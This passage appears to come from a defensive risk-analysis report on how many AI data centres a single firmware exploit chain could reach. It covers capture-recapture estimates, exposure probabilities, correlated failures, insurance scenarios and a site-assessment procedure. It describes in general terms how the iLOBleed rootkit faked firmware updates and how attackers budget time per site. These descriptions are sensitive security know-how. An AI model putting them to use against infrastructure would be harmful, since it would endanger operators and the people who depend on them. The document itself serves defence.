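Moore's team found 694 HPE controllers that still had their factory passwords, at 100 sites belonging to 84 organisations. Only six were on the public internet, so an outside scan would have missed more than 99% of them. Anyone with access to the right internal network could still have reached the other 688.

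An attacker can gain that foothold through the server itself. Farmer (2013) warned in *IPMI* that an attacker who has taken over a server has full access to the private management network behind it. Strict separation between servers and controllers may prevent this, but an internet scan can't distinguish a site that has it from one with no internal protection.

### Estimating how many sites are missing from two lists

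Analysts can also use capture-recapture, a method from ecology, to estimate how many devices their lists have missed. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later catches a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

Only a fraction of devices answer an internet scan. *Estimating IPv4 address space usage with capture-recapture* (Zander, Andrew and Armitage, 2013) therefore used the method to combine several incomplete sources, including scans and server logs, and estimated that at least 950 to 1,090 million addresses were in use.

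The same calculation works for AI data centres. Suppose one list has 120 sites, a second has 90, and 45 sites are on both (all the numbers in this example are illustrative). Half of the second list is also on the first. If the lists are independent, the first list has about half of all sites, so the total is about 240:

120 × 90 ÷ 45 = 240.

The two lists together name 120 + 90 − 45 = 165 different sites, so about 75 are on neither.

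Small lists call for a slightly adjusted formula, which *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses to estimate undetected cases of disease. It adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

(121 × 91 ÷ 46) − 1 = 238.

The standard formula for the variance gives

(121 × 91 × 75 × 45) ÷ (46² × 47) = 374,

where 75 and 45 are the numbers of sites found on only one of the lists. The square root is about 19, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 200 to 276. This range covers only chance. It is accurate only if the method's assumptions hold, and the Dutch study lists four of them:

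- the population is clearly defined and doesn't change;
- the analyst can reliably match entries between the lists;
- the lists don't rely on each other;
- every member of the population has the same chance of being on a given list.

AI data centres make all four assumptions hard to meet. New sites open every month, so both lists need to describe the same date. They also need the same definition of a site, because a list of campuses won't match a list of buildings. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) states that the matching usually has to be perfect to avoid bias. If the analyst misses 9 of the 45 shared sites because the lists use different names, only 36 matches remain and the estimate rises from 240 to 300.

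Dependence between the lists is the most serious problem. Two researchers who read the same press releases will find many of the same sites, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If one researcher looks for sites that the other tends to miss, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. In the next table, the two lists stay the same but the true number of sites varies.

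| True number of sites (illustrative) | Matches to expect from independent lists | Matches found | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 30 | 45 | 240 | 120 too low |
| 240 | 45 | 45 | 240 | None |
| 180 | 60 | 45 | 240 | 60 too high |

The lists alone aren't enough to determine which row is correct. The first row is the most likely for public lists of AI data centres, because most of these lists are more likely to include the same large sites. Lists can be dependent even if their compilers never saw each other's work. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) notes that this happens whenever some members of the population are easier to find than others on both lists.

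One remedy is to divide the sites into groups that are about equally easy to find, and estimate each group separately. *drpop* (2021) discusses a similar approach, in which two lists are independent only among cases in the same location. Here are the same 120 and 90 sites, divided by size:

| Sites (illustrative) | List 1 | List 2 | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60 | 50 | 40 | 75 |
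| Small | 60 | 40 | 5 | 480 |
| All sites, without dividing them | 120 | 90 | 45 | 240 |

The separate estimates add up to 555, more than twice the original estimate. The lists include 70 of the estimated 75 large sites but only 95 of the estimated 480 small ones. The estimate for small sites is very uncertain because it depends on five matches. With four matches it would be 600, and with six it would be 400. An analyst could report the number of large sites with some confidence but give only a broad range for the small ones.

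*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, because assessing the dependence between two lists requires a third. The analyst can then fit statistical models that allow for links between particular pairs of lists. Three lists allow eight such models, according to *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan*, and these can give quite different totals. For AI data centres, the third list should come from a different kind of source. If the first two use satellite images and company announcements, a utility's list of large customers would add more than another collection of news reports.

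Adding more lists cannot account for sites that had no chance of appearing on any of them. For example, a secret government site could be missing from satellite datasets, company announcements and public utility records. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) makes the general point that if the dependence between lists cannot be corrected for, the lists contain no information about the cases that nobody observed.

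An analyst could compare Lava's list of controllers with Moore's to estimate how many both had missed. The estimate would probably be too low, because both teams appear to have used Shodan. Even a perfect estimate would leave out controllers on closed management networks, because scans find only those that respond from the internet.

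## Calculating how many facilities one exploit chain could reach

An analyst with a list of comparable facilities can turn the four tests of exposure into a number. Each test removes some facilities from the list, so the expected number left at the end is a product:

expected exposed facilities = N × P(component) × P(affected version, given component) × P(reachable, given both) × P(unprotected, given all three).

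N is the number of facilities on the list. Each P is a share between 0 and 1, and "given" means the analyst measures that share only among facilities that met the earlier conditions.

Take a list of 500 facilities. (The numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative unless a source comes with them.) Suppose 60% have the affected component, 50% of those run an affected version, the attacker can reach 20% of those, and no remaining site has a protection that breaks the chain. Then

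500 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 1.00 = 30.

The count falls from 500 to 300, then to 150, then to 30. The final 100% is a cautious choice for an analyst who knows nothing about the sites' protections. If some sites are protected, the true number is lower than 30.

The result applies only to one exploit chain, one starting point and one date, so an analyst has to repeat the calculation for each kind of attacker, and again as operators install fixes.

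All four shares have to describe facilities, not servers. If 2% of servers are exposed and they are scattered at random, a facility with 100 servers has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87% chance of containing at least one. The conditions also have to hold for the same equipment. A site with one outdated server behind a firewall and one updated server the attacker can reach isn't exposed.

### Why average figures can mislead

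The only available figure for reachability is often an average across all sites. Using it in the formula is correct only if outdated sites are as easy to reach as the others. They may be easier to reach, because an operator with too few staff may neglect both updates and firewall rules.

Suppose the attacker can reach 100 of the 500 facilities, or 20% overall. These include 60 of the 150 outdated sites, but only 40 of the other 350. Reachability among outdated sites is therefore 40%, and the calculation becomes

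500 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 1.00 = 60.

The result has doubled, though the average across all sites is still 20%.

Outdated sites could also be less reachable than average if the flaw is old and the attacker is on the internet. In Moore's scans, older flaws were less common among internet hosts than inside company networks, while new flaws were almost equally common in both. The adjustment therefore depends partly on the flaw's age. If only 10% of the outdated sites were reachable, the example would give 15 exposed sites.

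The best remedy is to ask operators for the combined figure, such as how many of their sites run an affected version and are also reachable by an outside contractor. If the analyst knows only that 150 sites run an affected version and 100 are reachable, the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 100 sites.

### Chains that need two flaws

The same problem arises when a chain needs two flaws. Suppose flaw A is present at 40% of the 500 sites and flaw B at 50%, which makes 200 and 250 sites. If the flaws occur independently, both are present at

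500 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 100 sites.

The two percentages alone don't justify that answer. At most 200 sites can have both flaws, because only 200 have flaw A. The overlap could also be zero, because 200 and 250 add up to less than 500. In general, the smallest possible overlap is the sum of the two counts minus N, or zero if that is negative. If 300 of the 500 sites had one flaw and 350 had the other, at least 150 would have both.

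A shared platform raises the overlap towards the top of the range. In the next table, 200 of the sites use server platform X, which normally ships with both flawed products. Within each row, the flaws occur independently.

| Sites (illustrative) | Total | With flaw A | With flaw B | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on platform X | 200 | 180 | 190 | 171 |
| Built on anything else | 300 | 20 | 60 | 4 |
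| All sites | 500 | 200 | 250 | 175 |

The totals for A and B are the same as before, but 175 sites have both flaws instead of 100. An analyst can avoid most of this error by grouping the sites by platform before multiplying. If flaw A is only in one maker's servers and flaw B is only in a rival's, the chain can reach no sites, unless a site has both makers' servers and the chain can pass between them.

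A longer chain can reach as many sites as a shorter one. A third flaw that is independent of the others and present at half of all sites would cut an estimate of 100 sites to 50. If the third flaw instead comes with every server on platform X, at least 171 sites still have all three flaws.

Sometimes an attacker needs only one of two flaws, such as when either bypasses the same login. A tendency for the flaws to occur together then lowers the number of sites the attacker can reach instead of raising it. If flaw A is at 200 sites and flaw B is at 250, independence gives 100 sites with both and 200 + 250 − 100 = 350 with at least one. If every site with flaw A also has flaw B, the number with at least one falls to 250.

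### Putting ranges on the inputs

The examples so far treat every share as exactly known. In practice, an analyst might have good purchase records for the component, a vague statement from the supplier about versions and little more than a guess about reachability. Using a low, middle and high value for each input shows how uncertain each one is.

| Input (illustrative) | Low | Middle | High | Exposed sites if only this input changes |
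|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the component | 50% | 60% | 70% | 25 to 35 |
| Runs an affected version | 30% | 50% | 70% | 18 to 42 |
| Attacker can reach it | 10% | 20% | 40% | 15 to 60 |

Reachability matters most here because varying it across its range changes the result by 45 sites, compared with 24 for the version and 10 for the component. The analyst would therefore learn more from network diagrams than from better purchase records. If a survey of operators narrowed reachability to between 15% and 25%, the result would vary only from about 23 to 38 sites. If N is an estimate, for instance from capture-recapture, it needs a range too.

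Calculating every combination of the inputs shows how their errors combine, which changing one input at a time doesn't. Three values for each of three inputs make 27 combinations, few enough for a spreadsheet. The results range from 7.5 to 98 sites. If all 27 combinations are equally likely, the median is 30 and the mean is 35. The mean is higher because the high value for reachability is further from the middle value than the low one is. Four of the combinations, or 15%, give 70 sites or more.

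For continuous ranges, an analyst can use a Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces the list of combinations with random draws:

1. Draw a value for each input from its range.
2. Multiply the values to get the chance that a site is exposed.
3. For each site on the list, decide at random, with that chance, whether it is exposed, and count the exposed sites.
4. Repeat this perhaps 10,000 times and sort the totals.

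The third step adds random variation. Even if the analyst knew every input exactly, the total would vary around 30 with a standard deviation of about 5, assuming the sites were independent. Uncertainty about the inputs adds much more variation than this.

If the same cause affects two inputs, the first step shouldn't draw them independently, because doing so can make the worst outcomes look much rarer than they are. For example, the share of outdated sites and the share of reachable ones might both depend on how well operators are staffed, so that both are low, both medium or both high. The extremes would stay at 7.5 and 98 sites, but the mean would rise from 35 to 41 and the chance of 70 or more sites would rise from 15% to 33%.

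Reporting the chances of large totals is more useful than reporting a single average. *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos*, by CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, does this for the loss ratio, or claims as a share of premiums. It forecasts a 25% chance that the ratio will exceed plan by 10 points, a 10% chance of 20 points and a low single-digit chance of 30. Similarly, an analyst with the 27 combinations could report a 52% chance of at least 30 exposed sites, a 22% chance of at least 50 and a 15% chance of at least 70.

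### Checking the estimate against past flaws

An analyst can test the method on past flaws whose reach is now better known. The test is fair only if the analyst predicts a range for each flaw using only the information available on the day of disclosure. The analyst then checks how often the later count fell inside the predicted range. If the ranges for ten flaws were each meant to be right 80% of the time, about eight counts should fall inside. Accurate ranges would have only about a 3% chance of containing five or fewer of the counts, so a result that low would suggest the ranges are too narrow.

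The later count has to measure the same thing as the estimate. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the security company Black Kite scanned 18,160 AI suppliers from the outside and flagged a critical unpatched flaw at a third of them. Black Kite's research chief describes each flag as "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole". Such a count could help check the shares for component and version, but it couldn't confirm that an attacker would have got through.

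Good test cases are scarce. The best-documented flaws tend to be those that researchers can see from the internet, so a method that does well on them may still do badly on closed management networks. Insurance claims don't make up for the shortage. Böhme, Laube and Riek's *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (2019) points out that deductibles and underreporting keep the number of recorded cases low, and that old data become less useful as technology and attackers change. Analysts can get more from a short record by using counterfactual analysis, which estimates how a past event would have gone if some detail had been different. Beazley, Gallagher Re and Munich Re's *Triple threat* (2024) includes it in a method for modelling widespread malware. An analyst could ask, for example, how many sites a flaw would have exposed if attackers had found it a month before the supplier did.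 The answer is partly a judgement, so it can't test the model the way a measured case can.

The Geneva Association (2023), an insurance industry research body, found that models of cyber losses are still immature and that their results depend heavily on their assumptions. Exposure estimates for AI data centres have an even shorter track record.

### When many sites fail together

An expected number of 10 could mean that about 10 sites fail every year, or that none fails for years and then dozens fail in the same week. As the founder of the risk-modelling company Cyberwrite put it, "Expected loss and maximum exposure are different questions" (Hinton, 2026, *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*).

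Consider 100 sites that each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, where "failing" means an outage or a successful break-in. The expected number is 10 whether or not the sites fail together. The spread around it depends on the correlation between each pair of sites, written ρ:

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

Here n is the number of sites, 100, and p is each site's chance of failing, 0.1. If the sites fail independently, ρ is 0, so the variance is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 and the standard deviation is 3. If ρ is 0.3, the variance is 9 × (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 276.3 and the standard deviation is about 16.6. When one site has failed, a ρ of 0.3 raises the chance that any particular other site has also failed from 10% to 37%.

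Even a ρ of 0.03 doubles the standard deviation to 6. Insuring more sites reduces this risk only slightly if they share the flaw. With 1,000 independent sites, the standard deviation falls to about 1% of the total, but with a ρ of 0.3 it stays above 16%.

The correlation doesn't determine how likely the worst outcomes are. The two patterns below have the same mean and the same ρ of 0.3. In the "shared flaw" pattern, a serious flaw appears in 27% of years and each site then has a 37% chance of failing. In other years, no sites fail. In the "varying severity" pattern, known as a beta-binomial model, each year's chance of failure is drawn from a smooth distribution that ranges from mild years to very bad ones.

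| 100 sites at 10% each (illustrative) | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that more than 30 fail | Chance that more than 50 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 3 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Shared flaw, ρ = 0.3 | 10 | 16.6 | About 25% | Less than 0.1% |
| Varying severity, ρ = 0.3 | 10 | 16.6 | About 11% | About 4.5% |

A government worried about losing half its AI sites would want to know which pattern is closer to the truth. A few years of records won't be enough to tell, because under the shared-flaw pattern there is a 39% chance that three years in a row are quiet.

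Böhme and colleagues imagine an insurer with 200 policyholders, each with a 20% chance of losing $1 million, so the expected total loss is $40 million. If the losses are independent, a total of $100 million is more than ten standard deviations above that. But if a common event, such as a new flaw in standard software, determines 30% of the loss probability, the insurer faces what they call a "non-negligible" risk of losing $100 million. Premiums set at the expected loss would cover less than half of that amount.

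#### Correlation within and between operators

Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguish correlation between systems within a firm from correlation between firms. Insider attacks have a high correlation within the firm but a low one between firms, because a dishonest employee can damage many of an employer's systems but usually none of its competitors'. Worms that exploited Windows had a high correlation both within and between firms. Correlation within a firm affects whether it buys insurance, while correlation between an insurer's customers affects the price the insurer sets.

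AI data centres have few owners, so failures shared across one operator's sites can stop many data centres at once, even if operators fail independently of each other. Suppose five independent operators own 20 sites each, and every operator has a 10% annual chance of a failure that stops all its sites. The expected number of failed sites is again 10, but the standard deviation is 13.4, not much lower than the 16.6 above. The chance that at least 40 sites fail in a year is 8%.

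Sites can also fail together because an attack spreads from one to another. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) uses "systematic" for risks from a common vulnerability and "systemic" for risks from contagion. Two sites on separate continents with the same firmware have a systematic risk, even if they are not connected. If their operators also share a maintenance contractor, an intruder may be able to move from one site to the other, which is a systemic risk. Insurers have trouble separating these causes after a loss, and Rodriguez (2026), in *Data centre losses could cross policies and portfolios, Asia-Pacific insurers warn*, reports that shared power, contractors and networks make data centre losses harder to trace.

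Nobody has published a measured correlation for AI data centres, so the 0.3 is only an example. According to Böhme and colleagues, Böhme and Kataria tried to estimate correlation from attacks on 35 decoys around the world and found that activity at the decoys tended to rise and fall together. This is evidence that attacks are correlated, but decoys record attempts, and the correlation between successful break-ins could be higher or lower.

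### Would more varied equipment help?

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the best-known argument against uniform technology in *CyberInsecurity*, a paper about Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the US in 2002. They argued that spare computers do not protect against an attack on a flaw that the spares also have. Worms such as Slammer had spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much" about their next target. The paper's remedy was to use more than one kind of system, as a farmer plants more than one crop.

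A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases published the report, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Part of the argument fits AI data centres less well than home computers, because Slammer could pass directly between machines on the internet, while a well-run data centre keeps its management controllers on a closed network. The point about spares with the same flaw applies equally to data centres.

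In *Monoculture*, a reply printed beside a shorter version of Geer's case, Aucsmith (2003) argued that diversity costs money and adds complexity, because every extra platform needs its own purchasing, maintenance and custom software. Aucsmith noted that an airline standardises its aircraft to save money, rather than buying many types in case a design defect grounds one of them. For AI operators, more platforms also mean more products that can have flaws, more supplier notices to follow and more updates to test.

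In a simple model, an operator has 100 sites, and a serious flaw in a platform stops every site that uses it. The operator can run one platform at every site or divide the sites equally between two platforms. In the last column, staff have to divide their time between the two, so each platform is less well maintained.

| 100 sites (illustrative) | One platform | Two platforms | Two platforms, less upkeep |
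|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a serious flaw in each platform | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Expected number of sites stopped | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that some sites stop | 10% | 19% | 28% |
| Chance that all sites stop | 10% | 1% | 2% |

Diversity doesn't lower the expected number of stopped sites, and poorer upkeep raises that number. But diversity does make total failure much rarer, while making partial failure more common. This is a good trade if losing all the sites at once would be far worse than losing half of them twice, as it might be for an operator whose service can run on half its capacity.

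Adding a second platform does more harm than good if the attacker wants to steal a model that the operator stores at every site, because one break-in is enough. In this example, the second platform raises the chance of at least one break-in from 10% to 19%. The owner of a valuable model may do better to keep it on one well-defended platform, or at fewer sites.

*Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) uses game theory to model users, attackers and two competing suppliers. In the model, better security wins a supplier more users, and attackers target the supplier with more users whatever its defences, because one successful method then works on more victims. A rare platform may therefore attract fewer attacks than an equally flawed common one. The model covers products that become more useful as more people join, such as office software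 and social networks, so it applies only loosely to server firmware. A few AI data centres are also valuable enough for an attacker to study a rare platform just to reach them.

Products from different brands may still share vulnerabilities. Böhme and colleagues observe that the Windows monopoly has weakened since 2003, but that all the competing systems use common libraries such as OpenSSL. Longterm Wiki's *Concentrated Compute as a Cybersecurity Risk* asks a similar question about AI, namely whether more AMD chips would reduce the shared risk or whether NVIDIA and AMD sites would still share the same Linux kernel and training software. An exploit chain that needs a flaw in NVIDIA's driver would not work at AMD sites, but one that relies on Linux flaws instead could.

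Suppliers can also vary copies of the same product, so that an attack that works on one copy is less likely to work unchanged on another. The owner still has only one product to maintain. In 2006 Microsoft announced such "code-scrambling diversity" for Windows Vista, which CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) presents as a vindication of Geer. NVIDIA's audit of AMI's firmware suggests that management controllers may lack such defences.

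The strongest numbers in favour of diversity come from CyberCube's model of insured losses. In *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk*, Asiedu, Fullam and colleagues looked at the loss with a 1-in-200 chance of being exceeded in a year. At that level, combining customers who depend only on Amazon's cloud with customers who depend only on Microsoft's gave a diversification benefit of 37%, while spreading customers across countries gave 2%. Distance is much better protection against physical dangers such as hail, because one storm can't reach two continents. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) treats hail as a major risk for US data centres.

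In the same model, moving every customer from basic to advanced patching, network separation and backups cut the 1-in-200 loss by 57%, more than any mix of customers did. These results depend on a commercial model's assumptions, nobody has observed such losses, and the model covers ordinary companies rather than AI data centres. Still, the results suggest that an operator with a limited budget should consider updates and network separation before paying for a second platform.

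The Amazon and Microsoft example also shows that both sides of the debate can be right, because each customer uses only one cloud. Aucsmith's airline can standardise on one aircraft without a fault grounding the whole industry, as long as other airlines choose different ones. Similarly, a country could get much of the benefit of diversity if its AI operators differ from each other, even if each runs uniform systems. No single operator has much reason to arrange this, since the benefit goes mostly to others. A regulator or insurer who can see the whole list of sites is better placed to encourage it.

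### Failures without an attacker

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows machines around the world by sending out a faulty update to its Falcon software, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, gives estimates of 8.5 million affected machines and $5.4 billion in losses among Fortune 500 companies.

The four tests help explain why so many machines failed at once. They had the same component and received the same bad version. Firewalls didn't help, because the update came from a supplier that customers had chosen to trust. Updating quickly, the usual advice, didn't help either, because only machines that received the update crashed. For a chain of this kind, an analyst should use the share of machines the supplier can reach instead of the share an attacker can reach. The supplier's share may be close to 100% of connected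 machines.

A more recent case happened inside one company, Microsoft. On 12 November 2026, most Exchange Online users lost access to their email for almost 24 hours. Hinton reports that a defective fix for Microsoft's own network gateway servers caused the outage, and that at the worst point over 80% of those servers were not responding. An operator of AI data centres could have a similar failure if it installs the same driver or firmware on all its servers at once.

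In Asiedu and colleagues' model, better patching and network separation did not reduce the 1-in-200 loss from widespread outages, and backups reduced it by 22%. For widespread ransomware, the three measures together reduced the loss by 80%. An operator who has prepared well for attackers may therefore still be poorly prepared for an outage caused by a supplier's mistake.

### Insurers' scenarios

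Insurers model large joint failures because they have to hold enough money to pay many claims at once. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, modelled a hypothetical attack on a major payments system that would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. According to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*, Lloyd's acknowledged that attacks like this "have never been seen". The figure is the estimated loss if the attack happened, so an analyst needs a separate estimate of the attack's likelihood to calculate an expected loss.

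More recent work examines more closely how an attacker would get from one victim to many. Beazley, Gallagher Re and Munich Re built their malware scenarios around an attack path, which resembles tracing an exploit chain. In Cyber Industry Steering Group's *Multi-client targeted attacks*, four insurance and modelling companies call attacks on several chosen clients the "missing link" of catastrophe models. Such attacks may be a better model for AI data centres than a worm, because an attacker with one good exploit chain could choose a few dozen valuable sites and attack each separately.

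Insurers have only begun to include AI infrastructure. CyberCube's *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting* calls for explicit models of how a failure at a provider of computing, cloud services or AI models would spread to other companies. Physical damage is hard to model too. A Moody's expert told Reinsurance News that an attacker might tamper with the cooling or set off the sprinklers over the equipment. According to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, the reinsurer considers "extreme cyber accumulation", a huge number of claims from connected events, too large for private companies to carry. Governments would have to decide in advance who pays for the rest.

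### From exposed sites to successful attacks

Thirty exposed sites don't mean thirty break-ins. Attackers need time for each site, even when they have a working chain. They have to find the right equipment, adapt their tools to the local settings and avoid the staff who watch the network. The number of successful attacks is roughly

(the number of exposed sites, or the number attackers have time to try, whichever is smaller) × the share of attempts that succeed.

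Suppose one group of attackers has 20 days before operators close the flaw and needs two days to attack each site. It can try 10 of the 30 exposed sites. If 60% of attempts succeed, the group breaks into 6. Three groups with the same exploit chain could try all 30 and break into 18.

Automation has the same effect as extra groups. If AI tools cut the work to half a day per site, one group has time for 40 attempts, more than the number of exposed sites, and again breaks into 18. The damage is then limited by the number of exposed sites rather than the attackers' time. A 2026 framework from CyberCube describes the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in attacks as "collapsing from months to hours". The Bank for International Settlements' *A Mythos moment?* (2026) also finds that the most advanced AI models make attacks faster and larger in scale. It adds that the same models strengthen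 defence, and that the effect on systemic risk will depend on who has access to the best tools, the computing power to run them and the economic incentives. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing expose P&C industry's glass jaw?* suggests that actuaries reconsider how often their models assume attacks will happen.

Differences between sites also limit attackers, and are harder to overcome with automation. Two exposed sites may have different network layouts, monitoring and staff, so a method that works at one may fail or set off an alarm at the other. Sites built from the same reference design by the same integrator have fewer such differences. The 60% in the example is therefore an average, and attacks could almost always succeed at a group of identical sites but often fail elsewhere. An analyst who simulates attacks should draw one success rate for each group of similar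 sites, rather than a separate rate for every site.

If an operator detects the first break-in and warns the others, the 20 days may shrink to two. An attacker who expects this can prepare quietly at many sites and attack them all on the same day, but each extra site raises the risk of discovery during preparation, so the attacker may prefer to stop at a few large ones. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database have 28% of its listed IT power, so six well-chosen break-ins could matter more than eighteen.

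## Assessing a single site

Outsiders can estimate how many facilities a chain might reach, but usually only a site's operators can establish whether it is exposed. They can assess this in eight steps. They define the question in the first, collect evidence for the four tests of exposure in the next six, and check the work in the last.

The closest official guidance for the computing side is NIST's SP 800-234, which Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) completed in May 2026. It is an "overlay", meaning that it adapts 60 of NIST's general security rules for computer systems to high-performance computing, including the training of AI models. It doesn't cover everything an AI data centre needs. According to the draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a system with several tenants may need its own overlay. Of the rules for a site's physical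 surroundings, the draft adapts only those on emergency power and water damage, so it offers little help with the computers that control power and cooling.

### The eight steps and who does them

When the landlord, the hardware owner and the customer whose software runs on the servers are different companies, none of them can complete the assessment alone, because each controls part of the evidence.

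| Step | Who does it | Evidence that is good enough | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the exploit chain and the attacker's starting point | The company that would bear the loss, with the other two | A written statement of every flaw, the attacker's goal and the starting point | Two teams report different totals for the same site |
| 2. List every device | Each company, for its own equipment | Purchase records, network records and a walk through the halls agree | Network records show a device that isn't on the list |
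| 3. Record firmware versions | Hardware owner for servers, landlord for power and cooling (the customer adds its own software) | Attestation, or another reading that doesn't rely on the device's own report | Devices with the same version number behave differently |
| 4. Match versions to advisories | The same companies as in step 3 | A supplier's statement that names the exact model and version | A revised advisory adds a model that the operator had ruled out |
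| 5. Test network paths | Whoever runs the firewalls, testing from the attacker's starting point | A record of each connection attempt, and proof that the test works | Traffic logs show connections that the test missed |
| 6. Check for shared credentials and keys | Each company and its contractors | A comparison of the keys and accounts on every device | One password opens devices at two sites |
| 7. Record protections | The company that controls each setting | A dated test in which the protection stopped the chain | The setting differs after an update or restart |
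| 8. Verify the result | Someone who did none of the earlier steps | Repeating randomly chosen checks gives the same answers | The repeated checks give different answers |

The hardware owner is usually best placed to combine the results, since most of the devices belong to it. A landlord that doesn't want to hand over details of its control systems can instead give a written answer for each type of equipment and state what evidence supports it. If the landlord won't answer, the hardware owner records the equipment as unknown. This cooperation is easiest to secure before the lease is signed.

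### Starting with one chain

An operator who only looks for flaws will find too many to be useful. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) found at least one high-severity flaw in 98% of the start-up firmware it examined from 2025. The authors' company, Binarly, sells firmware analysis, and its collection of 80,000 firmware images covers laptops as well as servers. Even if the figure for AI servers is lower, having firmware flaws doesn't distinguish one site from another.

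The rest of this section uses an invented site with 2,500 servers, and all its numbers are illustrative. The chain has one flaw, in a login library called L, which lets anyone who can reach a device's login page take control of the device. The attacker already has access to the operator's office network and wants to stop the servers by cutting their power or cooling.

### Finding the devices that the inventory misses

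The list should include every networked device with its own firmware. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-8* reproduces NIST's general rule that a useful record includes the software's owner and version and, for networked devices, their names and addresses. The operator also needs columns for the brand on the label and the company that wrote the firmware. Tracing the device's components identifies that company. Without the company's name in the list, a search for it could miss a cooling unit sold under a server maker's brand.

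Inventories often miss network cards, UPS cards and the small computers that give staff remote access to a server's screen. They also often miss spares, which still have their factory firmware. A technician who replaces a failed board with a spare can therefore bring an old flaw back into an updated hall.

The operator can find some of these gaps with simple arithmetic. If each of the 2,500 servers has two network cards, and each card has its own controller, the list should have 5,000 card controllers. If it has only 4,930, either 70 are missing from the list or some servers differ from the standard design. The operator can then compare the list with the network switches' records of connected devices, which also reveal equipment that nobody bought through the usual channels. The operator can find devices that are off or unplugged only by walking through the halls and storerooms.

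Automated scans are less reliable in an AI data centre than in an ordinary office. Guo and colleagues warn in their draft that inventory scans from outside a high-performance system can slow it down or give wrong results. They suggest checking hardware over the management network or while the system is idle.

Scanning power and cooling equipment can be dangerous. Some controllers for pumps, breakers and chillers have simple network software, and may freeze or restart when they receive many connections or an unexpected message. In a hall with cold plates, a stopped coolant pump affects the servers within seconds. The landlord can avoid most of this risk by reading the records in the building management system, or by monitoring a copy of the network traffic without sending anything to the equipment. If an active scan is necessary, staff should try it on a spare controller first, then run it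 during planned maintenance with an engineer beside the manual controls.

### Why a controller's version report may be false

Most inventory software gets a controller's firmware version from the controller itself. In December 2021 the Tehran security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that exploited this. It hid in the firmware of iLO, the management controller in HPE's servers. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, attackers had used it against Iranian organisations, setting it to wipe the servers' disks repeatedly. Reinstalling the operating system didn't remove it.

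When an administrator tried to update an infected controller, the malware blocked the update, faked the installation and then displayed the new version number. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* shows an infected controller that reported version 2.55 but, because of a mistake by the attackers, still had the login page of version 2.30, which looked quite different. A person who opened the page might have noticed, but inventory software that collected only the version number would have recorded a successful update.

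HPE and Amnpardaz disagreed about how well updates protected servers. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's support forum, a customer quoted HPE's reply that it had fixed the flaw in 2017 and that its newer iLO 5 controllers weren't affected. An Amnpardaz employee answered that Amnpardaz had seen attacks on fully patched servers, including the newer generation, although it had found the persistent malware only in iLO 4. The employee added that an attacker could downgrade an updated controller to a version with the flaw. The newer servers had a setting to prevent this, but it was off by default.

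*DIVD-2021-00039*, a notice by Hulshof for a Dutch group that warns owners of vulnerable systems, recommended installing the latest firmware. That was good advice for a clean controller, but on an infected one the update would only have appeared to work. The affected servers were general-purpose models, and few AI data centres are likely to depend on them today. However, the version number that any controller reports for itself is equally weak evidence that an update worked.

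The operator therefore has to consider where each piece of evidence comes from:

| Evidence of the firmware version | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| The version on the device's own page | Altered firmware can display any number |
| The record of a successful update | The device itself may have supplied the record |
| A feature that only the new version has | Some suppliers add new features to old versions, and an attacker can imitate a feature |
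| A copy read directly from the memory chip and compared with the supplier's file | The comparison can flag harmless differences, such as saved settings |
| Attestation | It depends on sound hardware and a correct list of known versions |

In routine checks of a site with no sign of a break-in, the device's own report may be enough to find outdated firmware, because an attacker has no reason to fake an old version number. The operator needs stronger evidence to conclude that a device's firmware is up to date. Reading the memory chip directly is usually too slow to do on every device, since staff may have to shut down the server and open it.

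### Attestation

Attestation replaces the device's unsupported word with signed evidence. In a typical check:

1. The operator's checking software sends the component a random number.
2. Protected hardware or start-up code in the component calculates a hash of the firmware. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the firmware changes.
3. The component signs the hash and the random number with a secret key kept in its hardware.
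4. The checking software verifies the signature using the maker's certificate, and looks up the hash in a list of known versions.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing a good answer recorded earlier. Malware like iLOBleed could still display a false version number on a web page, but it couldn't sign a false hash without the key.

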